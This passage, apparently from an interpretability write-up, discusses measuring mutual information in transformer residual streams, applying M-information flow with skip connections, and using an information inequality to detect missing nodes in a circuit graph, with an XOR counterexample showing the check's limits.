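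The information at a single token position can also increase from one layer to the next. A Mary-and-John prompt ends in the same word, "to", whichever name occurs twice, so before the first attention layer the stream at the last position contains no information about which name is repeated. After attention copies information from earlier positions, it may contain a full bit. The information in the stream as a whole hasn't increased, because the earlier positions already contained that bit.

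To apply M-information flow to a residual network, we have to include everything that passes from one layer to the next. One way is to treat the residual stream at each position as a node with memory, whose edge to its copy in the next layer carries the running sum. If we included only the outputs of the heads and MLPs in one layer, we would leave out the skip connections, and the guarantee of an unbroken path would no longer hold.

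Mutual information also misses much of what later components do to the stream. In the four-layer model, later heads removed about 90% of an early head's output. If nothing interfered with the remaining tenth, it would contain as much information as the original, because dividing a number by ten doesn't destroy information. Mutual information falls only when the output is completely erased or confused with something else in the stream. If every layer's update is reversible, $I(M; h_\ell)$ stays the same from the first layer to the last, however much the network computes.

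The inequality can be used to check for missing parts of a graph. Suppose we record all the edges that cross from one step to the next. If the edges after the next step contain information about M that the earlier ones lack, that information must have come through something outside the graph. Venkatesh and colleagues propose this as a test for hidden nodes in the brain. In a transformer, it could show that a skip connection is missing from a circuit.

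Passing the check doesn't show that the graph is complete. In the XOR circuit, suppose a hidden node also sends B a copy of Z, and B computes its output from this copy instead of the one from C. The recorded edges contain everything needed to work out M, so the hidden node can't be detected from the recorded values. But cutting the hidden node's edge to B would change the output, while cutting the edge from C would have no effect.
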